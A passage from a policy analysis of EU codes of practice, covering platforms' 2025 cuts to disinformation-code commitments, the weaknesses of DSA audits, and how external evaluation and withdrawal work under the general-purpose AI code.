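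Leaving the code had few legal consequences for Twitter. The Commission had designated it as a very large platform that April, so the DSA's duties would apply to it from August whether or not it stayed. It lost the chance to cite the code as part of its answer to a systemic risk, but it no longer had to report every six months, and it had no commitments under the code when these became open to audit two years later. The attention it drew by leaving may have done it more harm, although the Commission's later proceedings against X rest on the DSA and not on the code.

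### The cuts of January 2025

The other large platforms stayed in the code but committed to fewer measures. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok signed new subscription documents between 13 and 20 January 2025, and the Commission published them on 22 January. Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, compared them with the 2022 documents and found that the number of accepted measures had fallen by 31%.

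The table gives 2025 figures for each service from Democracy Reporting International's slides, *Analysis of CoP Commitments*. The fourth column is a new count of the measures each company accepted in its form. The last column covers only the fact-checking chapter, which has 11 measures for platforms and one for fact-checkers.

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025, as published | Measures in 2025, counted from the forms | Fact-checking measures, 2022 and 2025 |
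|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | 21 | 0 and 0 |
| Bing | 75 | 34 | 34 | 9 and 0 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 48 | 44 | 11 and 0 |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | 42 | 0 and 0 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | 72 | 11 and 8 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | 58 | 11 and 0 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | 55 | 9 and 0 |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | 95 | 11 and 9 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | 95 | 11 and 9 |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | 30 | 0 and 0 |
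| Messenger | 34 | 31 | 31 | 0 and 0 |

LinkedIn is the only service for which the counts differ by more than one. Democracy Reporting International gives 47 in its paper and 48 in its slides, but the chapter figures in the slides add up to 51. Those figures include all seven measures on the integrity of services and all 14 on the code's public website, but LinkedIn accepted only four of the seven and ten of the 14. Correcting both errors reduces the 51 to 44. The total for Facebook and Instagram is 95, or 96 with the commitment on audits, which Meta's form still listed although the signatories had removed it from the code. The slides also give Google Advertising 79 measures for 2022 because they count 23 from a chapter that has 13. The paper's figure of 69 is right. With all these corrections, the overall fall is about 32%.

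That average understates the cuts, because companies kept most of the measures in the three chapters on running the code itself, which cover its website, Task-force and monitoring. In the other chapters, the slides' totals fall from 490 to 273 (44%). Google Advertising, for instance, still has 42 measures, but only nine of them are about advertising.

The fact-checking chapter had the largest proportional cut, at 64%. Google, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing left it completely. Two early accounts, EFCSN's *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) and Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*, named only the first three, but Microsoft accepted no measure from the chapter in its form for Bing.

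Every large service had accepted Commitment 27, under which companies were to develop, fund and work with an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to data. All seven services that had signed up to it dropped it. LinkedIn also dropped Commitment 26, on automated access to public data. This also affects reporting, because companies report under Commitment 26 how many researchers apply for data and how many they accept. Democracy Reporting International says the code's reports were the only source of such figures.

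Bing and LinkedIn also dropped the commitment to develop structural indicators. LinkedIn argued that the work of setting them up had "already occurred". A month later, the Commission and the Board were urging signatories to develop them.

### The reasons the companies gave

Google announced its decision before the documents came out. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote to a senior Commission official that fact-checking "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services" (Weatherbed, 2025, *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube*). He added that Google would leave all the fact-checking commitments before the code became a DSA code. In its form, Google (2025) wrote that Search and YouTube offered users "other methods" of judging accuracy, but did not name any. Google also left the chapter on political advertising because it planned to stop selling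 political adverts in the EU before a new law on them applied.

Google's only stated reason for dropping three advertising measures was that their drafting "could require" it to do things that were not reasonable, proportionate and effective, an objection a company could make to almost any rule. Google dropped Measure 2.1, which requires a policy against harmful disinformation in adverts, but kept Measure 2.3, under which it checks adverts against that policy. It is therefore still committed to checking adverts for disinformation, such as a sham cancer cure, without being committed under the code to having a rule against it. Google does have such rules, including one on unreliable claims, and can now change them without affecting its commitments.

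Microsoft submitted separate forms for its three services. LinkedIn (2025) argued that most of the measures it dropped were disproportionate to its risks, because its members use their real names in front of colleagues and employers. It reported that it had rated its remaining risk from disinformation as "Low" in its own assessments. Democracy Reporting International found this inconsistent with LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment, in which the company rated election misinformation as likely, critical in severity and "high" overall.

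The two ratings probably describe different stages, since residual risk is what remains after the company has taken precautions. But those precautions included outside fact-checkers, as Democracy Reporting International also notes. If fact-checkers help keep the risk low, the low risk is a poor reason to drop a commitment to work with them. LinkedIn also argued that it doesn't need measures for labelling disinformation because it removes it, but it still has to find out which posts are false in order to remove them.

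Microsoft's main reason for Bing, that the search engine doesn't host users' posts, is more specific. But it was equally true in 2022, when Microsoft accepted nine fact-checking measures for Bing. In the new form, Microsoft marked as "Unchanged" its reasons for refusing measures it had never accepted for Bing, so it is easy to see how many of the other refusals were new.

Microsoft used the simplified form for its advertising arm because the Commission had not designated that service as very large (Microsoft, 2025). It dropped the commitment to exchange good practice with the rest of the advertising industry, but wrote that its existing work matched "the spirit of cooperation".

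Meta cut its commitments least among the social networks. It kept nine fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram, but Meta (2025) wrote that it would keep them under review in light of its announcements of 7 January. Mark Zuckerberg had said that day that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Meta dropped its commitment to four advertising measures, writing that its policies or controls would continue but that it couldn't supply the figures the code asked for.

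TikTok (2025) accepted eight fact-checking measures "on the condition that other Signatories providing similar services do likewise". Google had signed its form for YouTube two days earlier without accepting any of the eight. If YouTube counts as a similar service, the condition was already unmet when TikTok signed. TikTok has apparently not invoked the condition to drop the measures, but Democracy Reporting International expects it to follow if Meta leaves.

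TikTok also declined Measure 21.3, on the design of warnings, saying it "does not currently use labelling or warning systems". That appears to conflict with the "unverified" label in its own reports. TikTok may have meant a narrower kind of label, but it didn't explain the difference.

### What changed afterwards

In June 2025 Google announced that it would remove fact-check snippets from its search results. These summarised a claim and a fact-checker's verdict on it, using data that fact-checkers added to their articles. EFCSN's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, its report on the first half of 2025, says that to EFCSN's knowledge Google did not tell the Task-force. Of the 22 organisations EFCSN surveyed that supplied this data, 18 expected the decision to worsen disinformation in Google Search.

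Removing the snippets did not break any fact-checking measure, because Google Search had dropped them all in January. A year earlier, the removal would probably have conflicted with Google's promises to show fact-checkers' work. The snippets may have been among the unnamed "other methods" that Google cited in January as a reason it did not need the measures.

Google's "not subscribed" answers for the second half of 2024 were a clearer example of non-performance. Google was still bound by its earlier commitments during that period, because its new subscription form did not take effect until January 2025.

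The same EFCSN survey, of 40 fact-checking organisations in 27 countries, allows a rough comparison between leaving the code and staying in it with fewer commitments. About 87% of respondents rated X's response to disinformation as inadequate, ineffective or non-existent, and 90% said the same of YouTube's, a difference of about one organisation. For Facebook, the share rose from about 21% in the previous survey to 52.5%, even though Meta had kept nearly all its fact-checking measures. Some respondents may have been reacting to Zuckerberg's announcement, and all of them have an interest in how platforms treat fact-checkers.

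Contracts are better evidence than opinions of what the companies were doing. Between January and June 2025, the organisations surveyed signed five agreements with Meta, three with TikTok and three with Google, but none of Google's paid for checking false claims in a particular country. Only one organisation had an agreement with Bing, and none reported one with LinkedIn. So the companies that kept the chapter were still hiring fact-checkers, at least in those six months, and those that left it mostly weren't.

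LinkedIn dropped the commitment on automated access to data but later gave the SIMODS researchers the only random samples they received. The researchers had requested the data under the DSA, which applied to every platform regardless of what it had signed. When a law covers the same subject, a company's withdrawal from a commitment can therefore be a poor guide to what it does.

As of December 2026, no large platform is known to have rejoined the code or readopted the measures it dropped. Microsoft's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), its March report on Bing, still uses the January 2025 subscription document, as does a later TikTok report. X remains outside the code. The number of signatories rose from 40 in January 2025 to 42 in February, but Microsoft's decision to sign separately for LinkedIn, Bing and its advertising arm would account for both additions.

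### Why the companies cut when they did

A company risks little by making or breaking a promise that nobody checks. Audits were due to begin in July 2025, which gave any company that was not keeping a promise good reason to start keeping it or drop it.

LinkedIn declined several measures, including those on media literacy and the exchange of good practice, partly because, it said, "the audit process will undercut LinkedIn's ability to address actual risk". It said that the code relies on terms such as "meaningful" and "critical thinking", whose meaning depends on the circumstances, while an auditor needs a fixed limit. As an example, it cited the DSA's phrase "without undue delay", for which it had to set one time limit for every case, including natural disasters. It also complained that its auditor treated trivial slips as failures.

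This argument has some merit, because an audit can lead a company to favour whatever is easiest to count. But Democracy Reporting International replies that the code's measures come with indicators and reporting questions, which make them easier to audit than the DSA's broad duties. LinkedIn was also selective in objecting to vagueness. It kept Measure 2.3, which requires it to check adverts only "as appropriate and commercially feasible", a phrase at least as vague as "critical thinking".

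The other companies also mentioned audits, but less often. Microsoft wrote that some measures were "not practicable in the context of the audit" of Bing, and that one on research funding was too unclear to audit. Meta dropped three measures on safe design and fact-check labels because they duplicated others and would make an audit more complex.

The pattern of the fact-checking cuts is stronger evidence for the audit explanation than these remarks are. Meta had by far the best programme and kept nine measures. TikTok's was patchier, and it kept eight with a condition attached. LinkedIn, Bing and YouTube, which had the least to show an auditor, all dropped the chapter.

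Two cases do not fit this pattern well. Google Search dropped the fact-checking chapter although it was showing fact-checks on a very large scale. Microsoft Advertising made the largest cut of all, although it was not a designated service and so did not face the yearly audit. WhatsApp and Messenger, which the Commission had not designated either, dropped only three measures each.

A rival explanation is that companies dropped measures on subjects the law now covered. An EU regulation on political advertising was due to apply from October 2025, and the Commission was preparing rules under Article 40 of the DSA on researchers' access to data. Counting each service separately, companies dropped 58 measures on political advertising and 28 under Commitment 27, which concerns researchers' access to data. Together these make up about a third of all the measures dropped, and a company could argue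 with some justification that they were no longer relevant.

TikTok already banned political adverts when it reported in 2023, so the ban alone can't explain why it left the political advertising chapter in 2025. Democracy Reporting International adds that a platform must still define political adverts to enforce a ban, and that two of the abandoned commitments were about agreeing on a definition and applying it consistently. The companies also dropped their voluntary commitments on researchers' access to data before the legal rules were ready. Google feared a conflict with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, and TikTok wrote that the commitment needed a joint industry effort that did not exist. TikTok's reason is probably true, but the companies had promised to create that joint effort.

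The pattern of cuts suggests that politics was not the main cause, though it could explain some of them. No new law replaced the 47 fact-checking measures, and the cuts came within two weeks of Zuckerberg's announcement, just as a US administration hostile to EU platform rules took office. But if politics had been the main cause, Meta should have cut the most, because its chief executive had publicly turned against fact-checking, and it cut the least. LinkedIn also dropped media literacy and structural indicators, which the American campaign hardly targeted.

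Another difficulty is that the signatories formally asked for recognition in October 2024, before the US election. Under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a company that wanted changes had to share its draft document together with that request. If companies followed this procedure, they had drafted some of the cuts before anyone knew who would be president. Publishing the drafts would largely settle the question.

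On the present evidence, the approaching audits best explain why services with weak fact-checking programmes left the fact-checking chapter, and new legislation explains much of what happened to political advertising and Commitment 27. Politics probably accounts for Meta's warning that it might leave later. It may also have led companies to expect, correctly, that the Commission would not object strongly.

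### Leaving the GPAI code

A signatory can leave the disinformation code by notifying the Task-force, but the general-purpose AI code has no well-known equivalent provision. It isn't clear whom a company would have to notify, or how far ahead. Since Article 53(4) of the AI Act makes reliance on a code optional (providers "may rely" on one), a company can presumably stop relying on it by telling the AI Office. The signature form lets a company leave out whole chapters when it signs, as xAI did. It would be odd if a company couldn't also drop a chapter later, but nobody seems to have tested this.

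None of the leading developers that signed the general-purpose AI code in 2025 had left it by September 2026. Eight small organisations dropped off the Commission's list of signatories and may have withdrawn, but the Commission gave no reason.

The consequences of leaving are clearer than the procedure. Like Meta, which declined to sign, a former signatory would have to justify its own methods of compliance, and would probably face more questions from the AI Office and less leniency over fines. It would also lose its place in the Taskforce of signatories, where the AI Office explains how it interprets the code.

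How difficult leaving is depends on why the company leaves. A developer that objects to the code on principle but keeps the same safety framework and tests could offer them as its alternative method, and would face little beyond extra paperwork. A developer that leaves to test its models less would find it much harder, because the AI Office already has its old framework and can ask why something weaker is now good enough. Nobody had the power under the disinformation code to demand such an explanation when LinkedIn gave up fact-checking.

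| | Disinformation code under the DSA | GPAI code under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest part a company can drop | A single measure | A whole chapter, if it can drop one after signing |
| What a company outside the code has to show | That its measures against systemic risk are effective | That it has an adequate alternative for each duty the code covers |
| What it avoids by leaving | A yearly audit of its commitments | No comparable yearly audit |
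| What the public can see | A new document with the company's reasons | A change in the list of names and chapters |

Nearly all of these features give AI developers more to lose by leaving the GPAI code. The code also has no audit for them to avoid, whereas the large platforms had something to gain by dropping commitments under the disinformation code before audits began in July 2025.

However, making a code harder to leave may lead signatories to break it secretly instead. Suppose a laboratory is rushing to release a model and wants to skip a test that the safety chapter requires. Under rules like the disinformation code's, it could drop that one measure, and fact-checkers and journalists would read about it within days. Under the GPAI code, it would have to give up the whole chapter and justify to the AI Office what it did instead. It might prefer to stay, skip the test and hope that nobody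 notices. Outsiders would be unlikely to catch it because they see few of the relevant documents.

Leaving the general-purpose AI code will probably have fewer drawbacks once European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, because developers will then be able to switch to something with greater legal weight. The AI Office would have to compare the standard with the code, measure by measure, to tell whether developers who left were doing less about safety, since a shorter list of signatories would not show this.

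## Audits of code commitments

Article 37 of the DSA gives auditors access to a company's data and premises and obliges the company to answer their questions. An auditor could therefore find out how many adverts a platform blocked in Bulgaria. Outside researchers have to trust the platform's own figure, and the fact-checker who complained that nobody could verify such figures had no right to see a company's records. The value of an audit depends mostly on the test the auditor applies and on what the auditor leaves out.

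### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure, which every very large platform follows each year.

1. The company chooses an auditor and pays it. It can't use a firm that has sold it related non-audit services in the past 12 months or has already audited it for ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result.
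2. Before the work starts, the company describes its internal controls, meaning the routines that are supposed to keep it compliant, and hands over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
3. The auditor tests each legal duty and each commitment the company has made under a recognised code. It can test the controls, or it can look directly at results, for instance by taking a sample of complaints and timing the replies.
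4. The auditor gives each duty and commitment one of the three grades described earlier, from "positive" to "negative", and then an overall opinion. One "negative" is enough to make the overall opinion negative.
5. The company has a month to answer the recommendations. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, and the Commission can use the results in its supervision, as EUR-Lex explains in its summary of the regulation.

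Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. Accountants use the same standard for a company's yearly accounts. The Commission chose it to secure "the highest level of rigor and depth", according to an explanation published by the Council of the EU. But the standard only covers how sure the auditor is that the company met the test, not how demanding the test was.

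Deloitte's *Independent Accountant’s Report* (2024) on Bing shows the usual arrangement. Microsoft asserted that Bing complied with the DSA and hired Deloitte to examine that assertion.

### The company supplies the benchmark

To check a duty or commitment, an auditor needs a benchmark, which is the test for whether it has been met. For example, the DSA requires platforms to deal with users' complaints in a "timely" manner, and an auditor can't check that without deciding how long is too long.

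The audited company usually decides what vague terms mean. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook's benchmark for "timely" was 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel calls that surprisingly lenient.

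EY, which audited Facebook, didn't take a view on either number. Its agreement with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY wrote in its assurance report that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. Holznagel found no place in the report where EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

This is partly due to the delegated regulation, which requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible units of measurement, since Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it. That seems right for the duties in the DSA itself, whose meaning a court can settle.

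The argument is weaker for a code. No court has ruled on what "commercially feasible" means in Measure 2.3 of the disinformation code, and the signatories wrote the phrase themselves. They also wrote into the code that they expect benchmarks to differ between signatories. This is reasonable, since a search engine and a video app can't check adverts in the same way, but it makes the results very hard to compare.

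A company that sets its own benchmarks and wants a good audit opinion has a reason to choose easy ones. Suppose an advert for a sham cancer cure shows a smiling patient and links to a page of false claims. One platform might set a benchmark of opening the linked page of every health advert before the advert runs. Another might open the page only if its software has flagged the advert, and the software does not flag a picture of a smiling patient. If the first platform follows its rule for 90% of health adverts and the second follows its own for 99%, the auditors could well fail the first and pass the second, although the first catches far more sham cures.

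DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem when it compared eight audit reports on the duty to let influencers declare that a post is advertising. The auditors used inconsistent methods and relied on standards that the platforms had defined.

Still, the audits have made some of these benchmarks public. Critics can now argue about whether 72 hours, previously an internal Meta policy, is reasonable.

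### What happened to the commitment on audits

In Commitment 44 of the 2022 disinformation code, very large platforms promised to undergo and pay for audits of their compliance with the code, carried out by independent auditors with expertise in risk management. The commitment was worded as "seeking alignment with the DSA", which was close to adoption at the time. No large platform is known to have published an audit of its compliance because of that commitment alone.

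The 2025 text ends at Commitment 43, as does the list of commitments in Microsoft's March 2026 report on Bing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) still gives the older total of 44 commitments for the recognised code.

Companies still have to be audited after the deletion of Commitment 44. Article 37 of the DSA covers commitments under recognised codes, so the promise to be audited became a legal duty when recognition took effect in July 2025. A company could have dropped Commitment 44 from its subscription document, but refusing an audit would now break the law. It can still give the auditor less to check by accepting fewer measures, as the largest platforms did in January 2025.

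### The 2024 round

Companies published the first DSA audits, of 19 services, at the end of 2024. Neither the hate speech code nor the disinformation code had been recognised yet, so the auditors had no code commitments to check. The criticisms of that round still matter for the codes, because mostly the same firms later audited the code commitments. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, better known for auditing accounts, did 17 of the 19 audits.

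The most serious complaint was that the audits had gaps. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG none on six of TikTok's, including the main duties on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating the companies on those points. EY reasoned that the Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, a trade body for large audit firms, had recommended this approach. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

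Holznagel finds no basis for these gaps in Article 37. The article does let an auditor explain why it could not reach an opinion, so its drafters expected some gaps. But EY wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully" with its requests, so EY had the access it needed. It would be strange if a regulator's suspicions about a platform excused the auditor from examining it.

Auditors also did little testing of their own. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send in large numbers of reports and watch what happened, as evaluators did under an earlier German law. EY also did not mention that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling did not stay switched on, a problem campaigners had already pointed out.

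On systemic risk, the auditors mainly checked whether a company had followed and documented a process, and rarely whether it had found the right risks. The reports by EY, KPMG and Deloitte also contained disclaimers about algorithms. EY's report on YouTube, for instance, gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems. This is a large omission, since YouTube's recommendations are one of the main ways it could spread a false claim.

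X's first audit, which FTI Consulting (2024) carried out from March to August 2024, did assess the duties that the Commission was investigating. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor in the round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told the auditors that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never gave them that assessment.

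X declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's report, published by X (2025), covers August 2024 to June 2025 and gives no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU laws require it periodically because a long relationship can make an auditor too friendly. X's timing makes it hard to believe that it switched for that reason. But companies don't always replace a critical auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that FTI rated Pornhub as failing to protect minors two years in a row. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports by the end of 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed audit firms.

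### The 2025 round and the hate speech code

The second round of audits covered 23 services. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive (the pornography site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open.

These overall opinions are almost useless for telling good companies from bad ones. The grades for individual duties are more informative. Of these, 79% were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% the year before. Companies may have improved, but the change may also partly reflect four services being new to the audits, auditors declining to judge, or companies learning what paperwork auditors like. X's new auditor, for example, gave no negative grades on individual duties but still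 gave X a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason.

This was also the first audit round to include a code, the one on hate speech. Seven services that had signed it were subject to audit, and five of them included results.

| Service | Opinion on the hate speech code in 2025 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
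| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments |
| Facebook | None, because of Commission investigations |
| Instagram | None, because of Commission investigations |
| X | None, although the auditor mentioned the code |
| TikTok | Code not yet included |

So readers got an actual opinion on only three of the seven. KPMG inferred the opinion for Snapchat from the grades for individual commitments, because the auditor did not state one.

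Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to EY's findings on the code, including a negative opinion for YouTube, for the period from 20 January to 31 May 2025. Under EY's criteria, YouTube failed a commitment if its controls worked for less than 95% of the period, if the error rate was above 5%, or if there was a "material qualitative variance", meaning a serious problem that the percentages don't capture.

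Under Commitment 2.1, platforms provide a way for anyone in the EU to report illegal hate speech. YouTube's menu for reporting a channel didn't work for people who were signed out, or for people signed in on a computer who had no channel of their own. They could use a web form in the help centre instead. EY graded this "positive with comments" and recommended that YouTube consider making the menu work for everyone. Google replied that it would consider the recommendation and decide how far a change was "necessary and appropriate".

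In Commitment 2.2, platforms agree to review reports promptly and remove illegal content. EY gave YouTube a negative grade because it had been too slow to handle two reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national authorities have approved and whose reports get priority. EY measured the delay against YouTube's own benchmark, so the same response times might have been acceptable if YouTube had allowed itself more time.

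Google did not state how many reports EY had examined. Two late reports would exceed 5% only in a sample of fewer than 40, so EY either used a small sample or treated the delays as serious in themselves. YouTube changed its process in March 2025, during the audit period, and says it has fixed the cause of the two missed deadlines, but EY didn't test the new process.

The grading seems harsh for two reports, and Google complains about the grading in general. EY examined 352 duties across Google's five services and graded 331 (94%) positive or positive with comments, but still gave all five services a negative overall opinion. Google had already dealt with 18 of the 21 failures by the time it replied.

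EY was much gentler on the broad duties. It gave Google Shopping a negative grade partly because one policy, on product ratings, lacked a short summary. But it found that all five services had "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risk under Article 35, and recommended only that Google document how it scores risks and keep better track of its deadlines. An auditor can easily prove that a summary is missing, but to fail YouTube on Article 35, EY would have had to argue that YouTube's measures didn't work, which is a much harder case to make against a client.

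The hate speech audits also added less new information than they might have. KPMG notes that the opinions on Commitment 2 for YouTube and LinkedIn were linked to the grades for the DSA's own rules on reporting illegal content, which the auditors were checking anyway. Unlike the disinformation code, the hate speech code has a yearly test of how many reports platforms review within 24 hours. The European Commission publishes the results, so readers can compare them with the audits.

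### The first audits of the disinformation code

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicted that every signatory of the disinformation code with a very large platform would have its first audit under the code in the 2025–2026 cycle. Companies have been publishing the reports from these audits at the end of 2026. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir wrote that some of the documents were still to come, so it is too early to compare the audit opinions platform by platform.

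Companies have signed up to the code for seven services that the Commission had designated by 2025: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, TikTok, LinkedIn and Bing. The code does not cover Google's other designated services, such as Google Maps and Google Play. If Google keeps its previous audit year, which ends on 31 May, the first audit of its code commitments will cover the 11 months after recognition took effect in July 2025.

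Auditors check only the measures a company has accepted. Facebook's auditor therefore has to check nine measures on fact-checking, while YouTube's checks none because YouTube has dropped fact-checking from its commitments. Facebook could get a negative opinion for falling short on one of these measures while YouTube gets a positive one, so the opinions can mislead anyone who reads them without the subscription documents.

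Auditors may not give an opinion on whether Facebook kept its commitments under the disinformation code. When they audited the hate speech code in 2025, they declined to judge platforms that the Commission was investigating, which excluded Facebook and Instagram, the two services whose fact-checkers spoke most favourably of them. If auditors treat the disinformation code the same way, the public will be less likely to learn whether platforms under investigation kept their commitments.

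The 2025 round also gives some idea of how auditors will handle vague commitments. EY's treatment of Article 35 suggests that they will not demand fixed limits for terms like "critical thinking", although LinkedIn predicted they would. A platform that has written down why it considers its advert checks "commercially feasible" will probably pass, perhaps with a recommendation to explain its reasons more fully. It is more likely to fail because figures for one country are missing. If auditors test those figures against the companies' own records, which no outside researcher has been able to do, this may be the most useful part of the audit, because the code consists so largely of reporting.

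Auditors can judge more boldly when they have an outside standard. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure their practices against them. Pornhub argued that checking the age of every visitor would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and graded the company non-compliant. The disinformation code's Task-force could similarly agree on common benchmarks, though any platform that expected to fail one could block it.

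### External evaluation under the GPAI code

The GPAI code has no yearly audit of whether signatories keep their commitments. Its safety chapter has a narrower requirement that independent outside experts test models that carry systemic risk. Unlike DSA auditors, who examine a company's conduct, these experts examine a model's capabilities, such as the ability to give a novice useful help with making a biological weapon.

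The requirement applies when a signatory fully assesses a model's systemic risks, which it must do before putting the model on the EU market. The evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure. The signatory must give them enough access, time and information to do the work properly. It can't store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers without their permission, because it could use the questions to train the model to pass.

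A developer can go without external evaluators in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Broadly, the new model must not create new kinds of risk or score higher on relevant tests than the earlier model, and the developer must know enough about the earlier one to make the comparison.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

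The exception for similar models avoids a lot of unnecessary testing, because a smaller and cheaper version of a tested model rarely needs a second external evaluation. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to find that its new model is similar to the old one. The exception for a failed search is harder to abuse openly, because the developer must tell the AI Office why it used no external evaluator. If it did use one, it must give the Office any available report, as far as confidentiality allows.

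The code also requires signatories to give some independent researchers free access to their models after release, so they can look for dangers that the first tests missed. Neither the researchers nor the evaluators check whether the company followed its own safety framework. If a company promised in its framework that a named manager would approve each release, and then released a model without that approval, an evaluator could test the model for a month and have no reason to notice.

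Article 92 of the AI Act partly fills the gap. It lets the Commission, through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents it has supplied are not enough. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation of systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

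| | DSA audit | External evaluation under the GPAI code | Article 92 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether the company kept the law and its code commitments | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Compliance with the AI Act, or a model's systemic risks |
| When it happens | Every year | Before a new model goes on the market, with two exceptions | When the Commission decides |
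| Who chooses the examiner | The company | The company | The Commission |
| What has to be published | The report, with sensitive parts removed | At most a summary of the company's own report | Nothing automatically |

Article 92 avoids the worst feature of the DSA audits, because an AI laboratory can't replace the Commission with a more lenient evaluator or write the test itself. Its weakness is that evaluations happen only when officials decide to act, whereas yearly audits also cover companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

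OpenAI will come under both systems. As the provider of a very large search engine, it will need a yearly DSA audit of ChatGPT, covering its systemic risk assessments and other DSA duties. Its commitments about the models underlying ChatGPT will not face a comparable yearly audit, although breaking them could do more harm.

### Are mandatory audits worth having?

The best argument for audits is that companies fix things when they know someone will check. Google dealt with 18 of 21 failures before it published its reply, and YouTube changed how it handled urgent reports during the audit period. These improvements are small, and some might have happened anyway, but they are more specific than anything the disinformation code achieved when companies only reported on themselves.

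Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies, because they pay the fees themselves and the amounts are minor for Google or Meta. The same fees could be a burden for a small AI developer, but an audit limited to the safety chapter would cover only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. LinkedIn's complaint that audits draw effort away from real risks deserves more attention. If a company gets the same "negative" for two late reports as for a useless safety policy, it will sensibly assign its staff to the late reports. Grading failures by seriousness would help and would cost nothing.

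The objection about competence is stronger. The accounting firms that dominate DSA audits won't give an opinion on how an algorithm is designed, and testing an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities takes even rarer skills. The GPAI code allows for a search that finds nobody, so its drafters evidently expected shortages. But checking whether a laboratory kept its commitments would mostly be ordinary audit work. An accountant can find out whether the laboratory ran the tests listed in its framework, who approved the release and when, without being able to judge the biology. Checking commitments and testing models could therefore be assigned to different people.

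Companies also worry about confidentiality. Under the DSA, they send the full audit report to the Commission and can remove sensitive material from the published version. In one case, the Commission refused to release a platform's risk assessment, partly to protect the purpose of the audit. The case went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Secrecy at AI laboratories is in some ways an argument for audits, because an auditor bound to confidentiality could read test records that are too dangerous to publish and report whether the tests took place. But outsiders would then have to trust the auditor. Holznagel could criticise Facebook's 72 hours because the number was in the published report. If a laboratory's auditor published a "positive" opinion but kept the benchmark secret, readers would know only that the company had passed a test that it might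 have written itself.

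## Enforcement against signatories and against companies outside the codes

An auditor can report that a company broke a commitment in a code, but only the Commission can fine the company, and only for breaking the law. If Facebook stopped paying its fact-checkers, the Commission could fine it only by showing that Facebook no longer had effective measures against a systemic risk, such as harm to elections.

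The AI Act also distinguishes breaking a code from breaking the law. A laboratory that skips a test it promised under the GPAI code has not broken the Act for that reason alone, but it has if, without the test, it failed to assess the model's risks properly. Codes still affect cases under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and the AI Act gives them a more definite role when the Commission sets a fine.

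### How a code can enter a DSA case

Both sides can use a code as evidence of whether a platform has dealt with a risk, but it helps the Commission more. Suppose the Commission accuses a platform of showing adverts for sham cancer cures, and the platform replies that it complied with Measure 2.3 on checking adverts. The Commission can answer that the measure only commits the platform to "commercially feasible" checks, while Article 35 of the DSA requires effective ones. Compliance is therefore a weak defence, but a breach would look bad because the platform would have failed to meet even the lower standard.

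Article 45(4) allows the Commission and the Board to invite signatories that systematically fail to comply to take action, but it has little force. It doesn't define a systematic failure, set a deadline or attach a penalty, and ignoring an invitation does not itself infringe the DSA. An invitation would at least put the company on notice, which could count against it in a later case under Article 35.

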